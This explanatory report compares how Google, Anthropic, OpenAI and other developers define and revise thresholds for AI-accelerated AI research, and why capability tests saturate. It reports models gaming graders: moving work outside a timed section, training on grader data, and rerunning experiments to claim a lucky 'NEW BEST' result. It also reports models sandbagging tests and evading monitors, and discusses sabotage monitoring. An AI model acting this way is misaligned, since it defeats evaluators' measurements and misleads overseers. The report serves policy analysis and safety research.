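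Google defines neither "substantially" nor "historical rates", and how much acceleration a company finds depends on which years it counts as historical. If a score rose by 6, 8 and 10 points in three successive years and then by 15, the latest gain would be 1.5 times the previous year's but almost 1.9 times the average of the three earlier years. When progress has been speeding up for a while, a company that keeps updating its baseline will find less acceleration than one that keeps an old baseline.

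### What Google does after a crossing

Google recommends a minimum level of security for each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND for how well a company protects its model weights. For chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, it recommends what it calls level 2+, which covers insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. It recommends level 3 for the acceleration threshold, where the extra measures may include preventing any one person from accessing the weights alone. For the automation threshold it recommends level 4, which may involve isolating the weights and strengthening data centre security.

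The gap between levels 3 and 4 reflects what a thief would gain. Google expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, so stolen weights would be less useful on their own, and stricter security might hold back innovation more than it was worth. But if the weights could replace a research team, a thief with enough computing power could use them to reach far more powerful AI in a short time. Google therefore accepts substantial losses to innovation at level 4, but adds that the whole industry has to adopt the same standard.

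These are recommendations, and Google can apply weaker security than recommended. It may judge its existing security adequate because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or it may decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Google also reviews how it deploys a model that has reached either level. Before the company releases the model externally or uses it internally for high-risk work, its internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable, based on a safety case (an assessable argument that the company has reduced the severe risks far enough). One of Google's examples of high-risk internal work is automating machine-learning R&D, so the company needs this approval to use a model for the same kind of work that brought it to the acceleration level. Google doesn't need the approval to develop the model further,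 though the security conditions still apply, and it makes no promise to halt like OpenAI's.

In April 2026, Google added a "tracked" level below these two. It covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Reaching this level leads to periodic assessments of misalignment risk, including the risk from internal use. The level has no speed component.

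### Alarms that move with the pace of progress

Google also considers speed outside AI research. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly before every critical capability level, including the biological and cyber ones. The alert is meant to go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is fast enough to make the safety buffer inadequate, Google may move the alert threshold or run its early-warning tests more often.

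The calculation is the same as for preparation time, except that it uses the interval between assessments instead of the time it takes to build a safeguard. Suppose the critical level is 100 on an invented score, and the next assessment is six months away. If models gain 10 points a year, they can gain 5 before then, so the alert should be set at 95. If they gain 25 points a year, it should be set at 87.5. At that faster rate, Google could also leave the alert at 95 and assess models about every ten weeks. Google doesn't publish such a formula, and it can base its alerts on expert judgement as well as scores.

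Google can also change an alert threshold so that it triggers later. When a model triggers an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If it finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert was set too early. But Google says it "may" adjust thresholds in both directions, so it isn't obliged to make alerts trigger earlier when progress speeds up.

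This is close to the suggestion that a company could use speed to decide where to set a level-based threshold, without setting a threshold for speed itself. Google also sets a threshold for speed. Its alerts help with dangers it has already identified, while its acceleration level responds to fast AI-driven progress regardless of what the resulting models can do.

### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

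The other companies' 2025 frameworks are simpler, and some may have changed since. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, had a threshold for automated AI R&D. A model would meet it if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon committed not to deploy a model that exceeded any of its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The automated R&D threshold depends only on the level of capability, and it is high. AI that made Amazon's researchers ten times as productive but could not replace them would not meet it.

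Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, had no separate category for AI research. It tracked "advanced autonomy," the ability to complete expert-level tasks without help, and counted AI R&D among those tasks. Here too, no threshold depended on the pace of progress. Models rated high or critical needed safeguards before deployment, and Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate.

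Meta and xAI had no AI R&D threshold. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 addressed loss of control by limiting how often a model could give dishonest answers on a test, which does not directly measure how much the model speeds up research.

### The wordings side by side

Suppose a company's AI systems have tripled its overall pace of progress for the past six months but can't yet do a whole team's work without people. By the arithmetic used for OpenAI's fivefold clause, tripling the pace takes about 25 times the research labour, so the systems would easily be worth an assistant for every researcher. Under OpenAI's wording, they would be at High, which requires better security, but not at Critical unless they already counted as superhuman scientists. Under Google's, they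 would be at the acceleration level if tripling the pace counts as "substantially" faster. They would not meet Amazon's threshold but would probably meet Anthropic's, which requires a doubling.

| Company and threshold | What meets it | Type | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Impact like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Level | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
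| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Level | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A generational improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustainably for several months | Rate | The same halt |
| OpenAI, loss-of-control tiers | Expert or better-than-expert work, combined with growing ability to evade monitoring | Level | No deployment while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
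| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Rate | Recommended security level 3; safety case before external release and high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation level 1 | Can fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities, at comparable cost | Level | Recommended security level 4; the same safety case |
| Amazon (2025) | Can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models | Level | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
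| Microsoft (2025) | High or critical rating for autonomy on expert tasks, including AI R&D | Level | Safeguards before deployment; a pause if Microsoft can't mitigate the risk |
| Meta (2025) | No AI R&D threshold | None | Nothing specific to AI R&D |
| xAI (2025) | No AI R&D threshold | None | Nothing specific to AI R&D |

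## Why has Anthropic kept rewriting its threshold?

Anthropic has reworded its AI R&D threshold four times since introducing it in October 2024. The first two rewrites changed what the threshold covered, and the last two came out of discussions about what its words meant. Anthropic writes in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize."

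| Version | Level that meets it | Speed that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | AI can cause "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same, now called AI R&D-4 | The same, now called AI R&D-5: two average years of 2018–24 progress in one |
| 3.0, February 2026 | None | A model could compress two years of 2018–24 progress into one |
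| 3.1, April 2026 | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost | Twice the pace expected without significant AI contributions |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same | Twice that pace, and also twice the fastest extended pace seen without such contributions |

### From self-copying to research

The autonomous replication threshold in Anthropic's first policy was a stopgap. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it got a better sense of the threats. It later decided that a model with the self-copying skills it had in mind wouldn't need ASL-3 safeguards. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its numbered sets of protections. ASL-3 security is meant to stop attackers who don't work for a state from stealing model weights.)

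In October 2024 Anthropic turned autonomous replication into a "checkpoint." If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer have to apply those safeguards automatically. A model reached the checkpoint if it could complete, by itself, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic assumed that a model unable to do this couldn't automate AI research either, so it didn't have to test for research ability directly.

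Anthropic had two reasons for the new AI R&D threshold. AI that greatly advanced AI development might create risks faster than the company could assess them. It might also be an early sign that AI could soon automate research in other fields.

### Why one threshold became two

AI could meet the 2024 threshold either by replacing a junior researcher or by dramatically speeding up progress. These are very different, since a company could automate its most junior research jobs and see little change in its overall pace. Anthropic nevertheless set the same safeguards for both, at least ASL-3 security and probably something stronger, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration."

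In March 2025 Anthropic set separate thresholds and safeguards for AI that could do a junior researcher's work and AI that could greatly accelerate progress. The first threshold, AI R&D-4, called for ASL-3 security (the two numbering schemes don't match) and a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The second, AI R&D-5, called for a similar argument and at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the model's weights from theft by states. Anthropic thus no longer expected a model that could automate entry-level research to need more than ASL-3 security. Two months later, it explained that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, not from stolen weights.

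The speed threshold came with explicit arithmetic. It would be met if Anthropic observed or projected a year in which the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. To estimate an average year, Anthropic multiplied three factors. The compute used to train leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, were worth a further 3-fold:

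4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two such years in one would mean growth of 35² = 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

The 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the true figure was 2, growth averaged about 24 times a year, and the threshold should have been about 550. If the true figure was 4, the threshold should have been about 2,200.

The detailed definition also left out the cause of the growth. Anthropic described AI R&D-5 as the ability "to cause" dramatic acceleration, but the numerical test measured only how much the world's best model had improved. A rival could in principle have met the test by buying an enormous number of chips, even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

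### The 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed the junior-researcher threshold, AI R&D-4. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. To rely less on those judgements, it had already decided to publish a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

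Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has no threshold for replacing a junior researcher. Sabotage now has its own threshold, which depends on how heavily people rely on AI systems, what those systems can access, and how capable they are of acting on their own and deceiving people. This seems to fit the danger better, because an AI system with access to its successors' training could do great harm even if it were bad at half of a junior researcher's job.

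Anthropic reduced the earlier definition to a single sentence based only on speed. A model met the threshold if it could "compress" two years of progress at the 2018–24 pace into one. Anthropic dropped the 35-fold estimate and the reference to the world's most capable model. It called the new definition a "working operationalization" of a broader concern about AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now it would test only for AI research, which is easier to assess and could quickly bring on the other dangers.

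### Twice the progress or twice the productivity?

Anthropic replaced the new sentence after less than six weeks. Readers had pointed out that "compressing" two years of progress could refer to researchers' output or to the resulting improvement in AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) chose the second meaning and set the threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities."

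In the policy's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold yearly growth. By the simplest model described earlier, doubling researchers' productivity would bring only about 14-fold growth (a factor of 3 from compute times 3^1.4 ≈ 4.7 from algorithms).

Both 1,000 and 81 represent two normal years of progress in one, so the drop doesn't mean that Anthropic lowered the bar. The 2025 figure used an estimate of what a normal year had been, while 81 assumes ninefold progress in a normal year only as an illustration. Since April, the policy hasn't contained any estimate of normal progress.

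Version 3.1 changed the baseline, though Anthropic announced the revision as a clarification that didn't significantly change the substance. Anthropic had previously compared progress with the pace of 2018–24. In version 3.1, it used the pace it would expect today "in the absence of significant AI contributions," which nobody can observe.

It also brought back a capability level, set far higher than the old one. AI reaches this level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. If those employees hypothetically cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would meet the threshold, but replacing nine in ten of them would not be enough.

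This level can catch a change that a measure of speed would miss. If a company replaced all its researchers with AI one for one, it would have as much research labour as before, so progress might continue at the old pace. The speed half covers the opposite case, in which AI speeds up research substantially before automating all of it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that this could happen in its February risk report.

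### The two baselines

Under the April wording, a company could cross the threshold even if its pace of progress was steady or falling, as long as AI was making up for a slowdown from other causes. In July, Anthropic ruled this out by adding a second baseline.

Let R be the current pace of progress, N the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant AI contributions to its research, and H the fastest extended pace it has observed without such contributions. The speed tests are then:

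- Version 3.1: R ≥ 2N
- Version 3.4: R ≥ 2N and R ≥ 2H

The historical baseline H excludes a company that progresses at a steady pace. The expected baseline N excludes one that has sped up mainly by buying chips or hiring people, because N rises as the company adds chips and staff.

The footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations. If three successive generations brought gains at yearly rates of 14, 8 and 8 points over equal periods, H would be their average, 10, and the company would need a pace of twice that, 20, to cross the threshold. Without the footnote, someone could argue that the threshold was 28, twice the rate of the fastest generation.

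It is less clear which years count as free of significant AI contributions. Zinner reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that it was fairly confident factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025. If the faster pace lasted for three generations before AI's contribution became significant, it would qualify as H. A company that had gone from 10 points a year to 15 for unrelated reasons would then need 30 to cross the threshold, instead of the 20 required under its earlier pace.

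Version 3.4 still requires automation to plausibly explain much of the doubling, and it tightens another condition. The trend must now seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration" if it continues. The April wording was "could lead", which is much easier to satisfy. A company whose pace doubled and then levelled off might therefore not cross the threshold, even though it would have half as long as before to prepare for each new capability.

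The threshold's wording makes it easier to meet, because Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling rather than wait until it has measured one. Zinner points out that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic relied on expectation when it declared in November that it had met the threshold. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

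### Should steady progress be exempt?

The easiest way to judge the July ruling is to follow one company for several years. In this invented example, the company's fastest pace without AI was 10 points a year.

| Year | Expected pace without AI (N) | AI multiplies it by | Actual pace (R) | April 2026 test | July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | not met | not met |
| 2 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 | not met | not met |
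| 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | met | not met |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | met | not met |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 20 | met | met |

For the first four years, new ideas get harder to find, and AI exactly makes up the difference. In the fifth year, AI's contribution doubles again but ideas get no harder to find, so the pace jumps to 20. The April test gives two years' warning of the jump, but the July test gives none unless Anthropic foresees the jump and declares the threshold met based on its forecast.

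Anthropic defends the ruling by arguing that AI's help and the slowdown from other factors might continue to cancel out. That would have seemed reasonable in year 4, since they had cancelled out for three years, but they may not keep doing so. A steady pace that depends on two large opposing effects is more fragile than one produced by people working as they always have, and comparing progress with the historical baseline doesn't distinguish between the two.

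The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the other half of the threshold. A company progressing at a steady pace meets the threshold if AI could do all the research at an acceptable cost, but not if AI supplies most of the progress and still needs people for the rest. Many of the planned safeguards, such as logging AI systems' actions and monitoring them for signs of sabotage, address risks that come from handing research to AI, so the company in the example needs them about as much in year 4 as in year 5.

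On the other hand, steady progress leaves as much time to prepare as before, so the ruling fits one of the main reasons for caring about speed. It also involves less guesswork, because the historical pace is on record, while a company's pace without AI becomes harder to estimate the longer AI has been part of the research. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage risk covers companies that rely heavily on AI, whatever their pace.

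The ruling therefore makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it doesn't show that AI is contributing little. Anthropic's policy suggests that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible, and the April test would be a natural candidate.

### Changing the rules as the line gets closer

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, one week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The revision made the speed test harder to meet just as the company was about to apply it. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by the cut-off date.

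The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the new wording "harder to parse but fine" but objects to the habit of rewriting. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading company would change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing, and that they would probably also act on an obvious danger their thresholds had missed. Mowshowitz would still prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because a commitment is meant to settle the matter before a company has a model it wants to release quickly.

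Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to adopt strict ones. The July ruling shows the difficulty, because Anthropic had a real argument for it, but one that would have been more convincing a year earlier, when less depended on the answer. In Anthropic's favour, it declared the stricter threshold met four months later, so the rewrite didn't make the threshold impossible to reach.

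### What happens after a crossing

In 2025, crossing the AI R&D-5 threshold would have restricted what Anthropic could do next. The company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold, it had to specify those safeguards, which would have included security against theft by states. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without comparable protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

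In version 3.0, Anthropic based the whole policy on the reasoning behind that footnote. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would be unable to do useful safety research. As GovAI notes, the strong security once tied to the threshold became an industry-wide recommendation, though Anthropic didn't lower its existing protections.

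The policy now lists what Anthropic itself plans to do at the AI R&D threshold:

- **Security research:** Run ambitious "moonshot" projects to find unconventional ways of protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- **Internal monitoring:** Keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.
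- **Alignment assessments:** Study its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and test whether its own auditing methods can be fooled.
- **Safeguard testing:** Get better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find them.
- **Reporting:** Publish its progress and notable findings on all of this in risk reports, subject to review by at least one outside party.

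Anthropic began much of this work without waiting for the threshold to be crossed. It had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it completed the safeguard-testing goal on 6 October, a month before it declared the threshold met. That goal was narrower than the policy's wording suggests, since it covered only the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons.

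Crossing the threshold has two main consequences by itself, the first of which is outside review. When a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has redacted information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, Anthropic must give an almost unredacted copy to at least one external reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer is asked to publish an assessment within 30 days, including an opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

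The second is a set of promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can make that argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, it must match their safety and delay until it does. These promises leave a large gap, because neither requires Anthropic to slow down when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

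Both consequences depend on a particular model having crossed the threshold, which fits a capability level better than a rate of progress. In November, Anthropic based its finding on its overall pace and on models it hadn't built yet. That doesn't mean any existing model had crossed the threshold, so it's unclear whether the requirement for outside review applied. The promises about competitors might apply, because they also cover models a company will develop imminently. According to Zinner, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

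The policy doesn't include the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in its own research. Amodei describes the company's recent steps of this kind as voluntary.

Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. The next change may come in a separate document. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in its October roadmap, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough without rules on the pace of research.

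## How is a capability level tested, and why do the tests run out?

No company can directly test whether AI could replace its whole research staff, short of trying it. Developers instead give a model much easier tasks, such as making a slow program run faster. A model that could replace a research staff could surely do that, so a model that fails is below the threshold. These rule-out tests are conclusive only when the model fails, because plenty of people can speed up a program but couldn't run a research laboratory.

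The value of such a test depends on how often models below the threshold would pass it. Suppose testers initially see a 10 per cent chance that a new model is above the threshold, and a model above it would pass 95 per cent of the time. If models below the threshold pass only 30 per cent of the time, a failure cuts the chance to under 1 per cent and a pass raises it to 26 per cent. Once models below the threshold also pass 95 per cent of the time, neither result changes the 10 per cent estimate. Testers call this saturation, which means models score so high that the test no longer separates them.

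A rule-in test would show that a model is above the threshold, because only such a model could pass it. For AI research, the test would have to include months of open-ended work, and somebody would have to judge the results.

### Did the model really fail?

A test can rule out a dangerous capability only if the model fails it for lack of ability. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

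Results can also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, sped up a piece of chip-level code 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one with 40 hours. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the same model from just under the eight-hour mark to well over the 40-hour mark.

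A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI had to prompt the behaviour, and it found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. But according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. If a model can recognise a test and hide its ability, testers need separate evidence that it tried.

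### How Claude Mythos Preview outgrew its tests

Anthropic had trouble ruling out that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached its junior-researcher threshold, and in February 2026 it reported the same trouble with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The problem got worse with the model after that, Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic announced this model, offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and published its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.

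The card includes a set of AI research tasks that Anthropic previously used as rule-out tests. It gives the equivalent hours of human work for some scores.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up chip-level code | 252× | 190× | 399× | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
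| Speeding up language-model training | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | Above 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | Above 12 = 4 hours |
| Building a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

Mythos Preview passed every mark representing four or eight hours of human work and two of the three representing 40 hours, missing only the one for the compiler. But no mark represents more than 40 hours, and research projects can last for months. The only mark for speeding up training is fourfold, so Anthropic has no human equivalent for a 52-fold speed-up. The scores are also noisy. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.5 on three of the five tasks.

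Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that its models were below the threshold. It had stopped reporting some of the tasks because recent models all did about equally well on them. It reported the rest for comparison but didn't use them in its decision.

In some runs, the model also cheated in ways that had not appeared in these tests before. In the training task, it noticed that one function ran outside the timed section and moved all the work there, so the timed code only had to look up the answer. In the forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic's checks caught both tricks. The company left those runs out of the final scores and had people examine the best-scoring runs. Checks that looked only for known forms of cheating could have missed both tricks.

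### Asking the staff

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do so after three months' work on the scaffold. Anthropic didn't discuss the answers with respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had for the previous model. If only the people who said yes are asked to reconsider, the numbers can fall but not rise.

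The survey question was about an entry-level job, while the threshold in force since that month required AI to replace all research scientists and engineers. The survey therefore works as another rule-out test, since a model that can't replace a newcomer can't replace everyone. It has the same weakness as the tasks, because even if all 18 respondents had said yes, Anthropic would still have had to find out whether the model could replace senior staff.

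The respondents found the model weak at managing a vague, week-long task by itself, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own work. In one example Anthropic published from internal reports, the model got four facts wrong in a tutorial about a type of chip. Errors remained after the user had twice asked it to check the facts. In another, it had finished optimising a program but ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as its "NEW BEST," although its typical time was about 7.58.

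These failures look serious for a researcher, whose results other people need to be able to trust. But Anthropic chose them to illustrate the model's limits, so they don't show how often it fails. A model with these faults might also still speed up research a great deal, because people could catch its mistakes. Anthropic thought this unlikely, since so many skilled people and so much computing power already go into improving models. It expected that a narrow skill strong enough to transform its research would be obvious to staff.

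An outside partner tested the model on a machine-learning problem whose solution was unpublished. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. They also found that the model was overconfident and tested its ideas too little. Their time for experiments was limited, so the result is only a lower limit on the model's ability. But the problem was unusually easy to automate, because it was well defined and the model could quickly check its answers.

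### One officer's judgement

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model." It based the decision mainly on its extensive use of the model, which didn't seem close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, made this qualitative judgement after talking with employees and observing their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for the judgement. The card also introduced a measure of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which showed a recent acceleration.

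Daily use may well be better evidence than the tests, because it includes the vague, long-running work that the tests leave out. But nobody can repeat it or compare one model's result precisely with the next. Anthropic also hadn't said in advance what the officer would need to see to conclude that a model had crossed the threshold. When Mythos Preview passed the tasks, Anthropic could correctly say that they had only ever been tests for ruling the capability out. After that, though, no score on those tasks could have shown that a model was over the threshold.

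### OpenAI replaces its tests

OpenAI has kept a set of scored tests for AI self-improvement by replacing those that stop being informative. In December 2025, it used four tests for GPT-5.2 (OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA). By the launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it had a suite of five, and the only test kept from the earlier four was a revised MLE-Bench. OpenAI later explained that one of the previous tests was becoming saturated and that OPQA contained problems no model could have solved under the test conditions. When a test includes impossible problems, scores level off below full marks, and testers could mistake this for a limit on the models' ability.

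The first of the five tests is the research-debugging test already described, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 78 per cent in September by solving 32 of 41 bugs. With so few problems, chance could easily shift the score by six points either way. OpenAI thinks debugging may give an early sign of research ability, because bugs waste computing power and researchers' time, and finding them often means searching through a lot of material without building anything new.

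The other four tests ask a model to:

- write fast code for OpenAI's own chips;
- speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip;
- improve one of three existing models on one of four benchmarks, within five hours;
- solve 72 machine-learning competition problems.

Some scoring rules have a built-in ceiling. In the small-model training test, the score is the share of the original training time that the AI saves. The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, so training takes 27.62 per cent of the original time and is about 3.6 times as fast. An AI that doubled that speed would score about 86 per cent, and doubling it again would add only about seven more points. Scores would seem to level off even though the speed doubled each time.

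In the test of improving existing models, an AI gets full marks if it matches a reference version trained by the model's original developer, even if it beats that version by a wide margin. In the competition test, OpenAI changed the level needed for a top score by comparing a model's solutions with strong ones produced using extra computing power. OpenAI says the revised test is closer to saturation than the original but gives more information, because it keeps the most informative problems and adds new ones.

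OpenAI says its small training test doesn't show that a model could design and carry out training at frontier scale. This makes the test weaker evidence for a threshold like Anthropic's, but it matters less for OpenAI's High threshold, since a research assistant doesn't have to manage the company's largest training run.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) found in July that none of its three new models met the High threshold for self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was also below the threshold in September. Ten and a half weeks later, in November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had met it but the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had not. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model meeting the threshold that it was deploying externally, so an internal model may have met it earlier. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting the result "rather than dodging" but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment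 checks would be enough when they mattered most.

OpenAI sets indicative scores for High capability, and reaching them counts as evidence that a model has that capability, even though the test is easier than full research work. This inference can be wrong if a model is good at debugging but poor at everything else a research engineer does. The mistake would lead to safeguards being introduced too early, which usually does less harm than introducing them too late.

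Testing will be harder at the next level, Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests for Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity, but for self-improvement it has only tests for High and some "additional informational assessments." OpenAI would need much harder tasks to tell a strong assistant from a superhuman research scientist.

### Measuring ability in human hours

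METR's time horizon puts models on a single scale that, unlike a percentage score, has no maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it, defines it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first paid skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. It then had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to their success rates, which fall as the human time rises. If h is the horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, a simple version of the curve is:

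Chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

When a task's length t equals the model's horizon h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 90 per cent of three-hour tasks but only 20 per cent of 108-hour tasks. It would reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks shorter than about seven hours. The real curve can be steeper or flatter, but higher reliability always means shorter tasks, and a company that wanted to hand over work without supervision would need much more than a 50 per cent chance of success.

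The hours measure how hard the task is for a person, not how long the model works, which may be only minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the paper's authors, opens with the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

A company could turn the time horizon into a level-based threshold by choosing a number of hours. Anthropic's old checkpoint for autonomy, which used software tasks of two to eight hours, was close to this. But METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original time horizon took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

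METR added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Models did much worse on some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by trial and reward, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A good choice of research direction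 is harder to reward because it may take months to learn whether it was good. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

For an AI R&D threshold, the best measurement therefore doesn't cover the most important part of the job. A model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks may still be unable to do 27 hours of a research leader's work. But because of that horizon, a rule-out test made of checkable tasks now has to be very long.

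### The price of a harder test

Long tests are expensive because people have to take them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the work of inventing the tasks. The $100,000 cost of GPQA, a well-known science test, shocked many academics in 2024.

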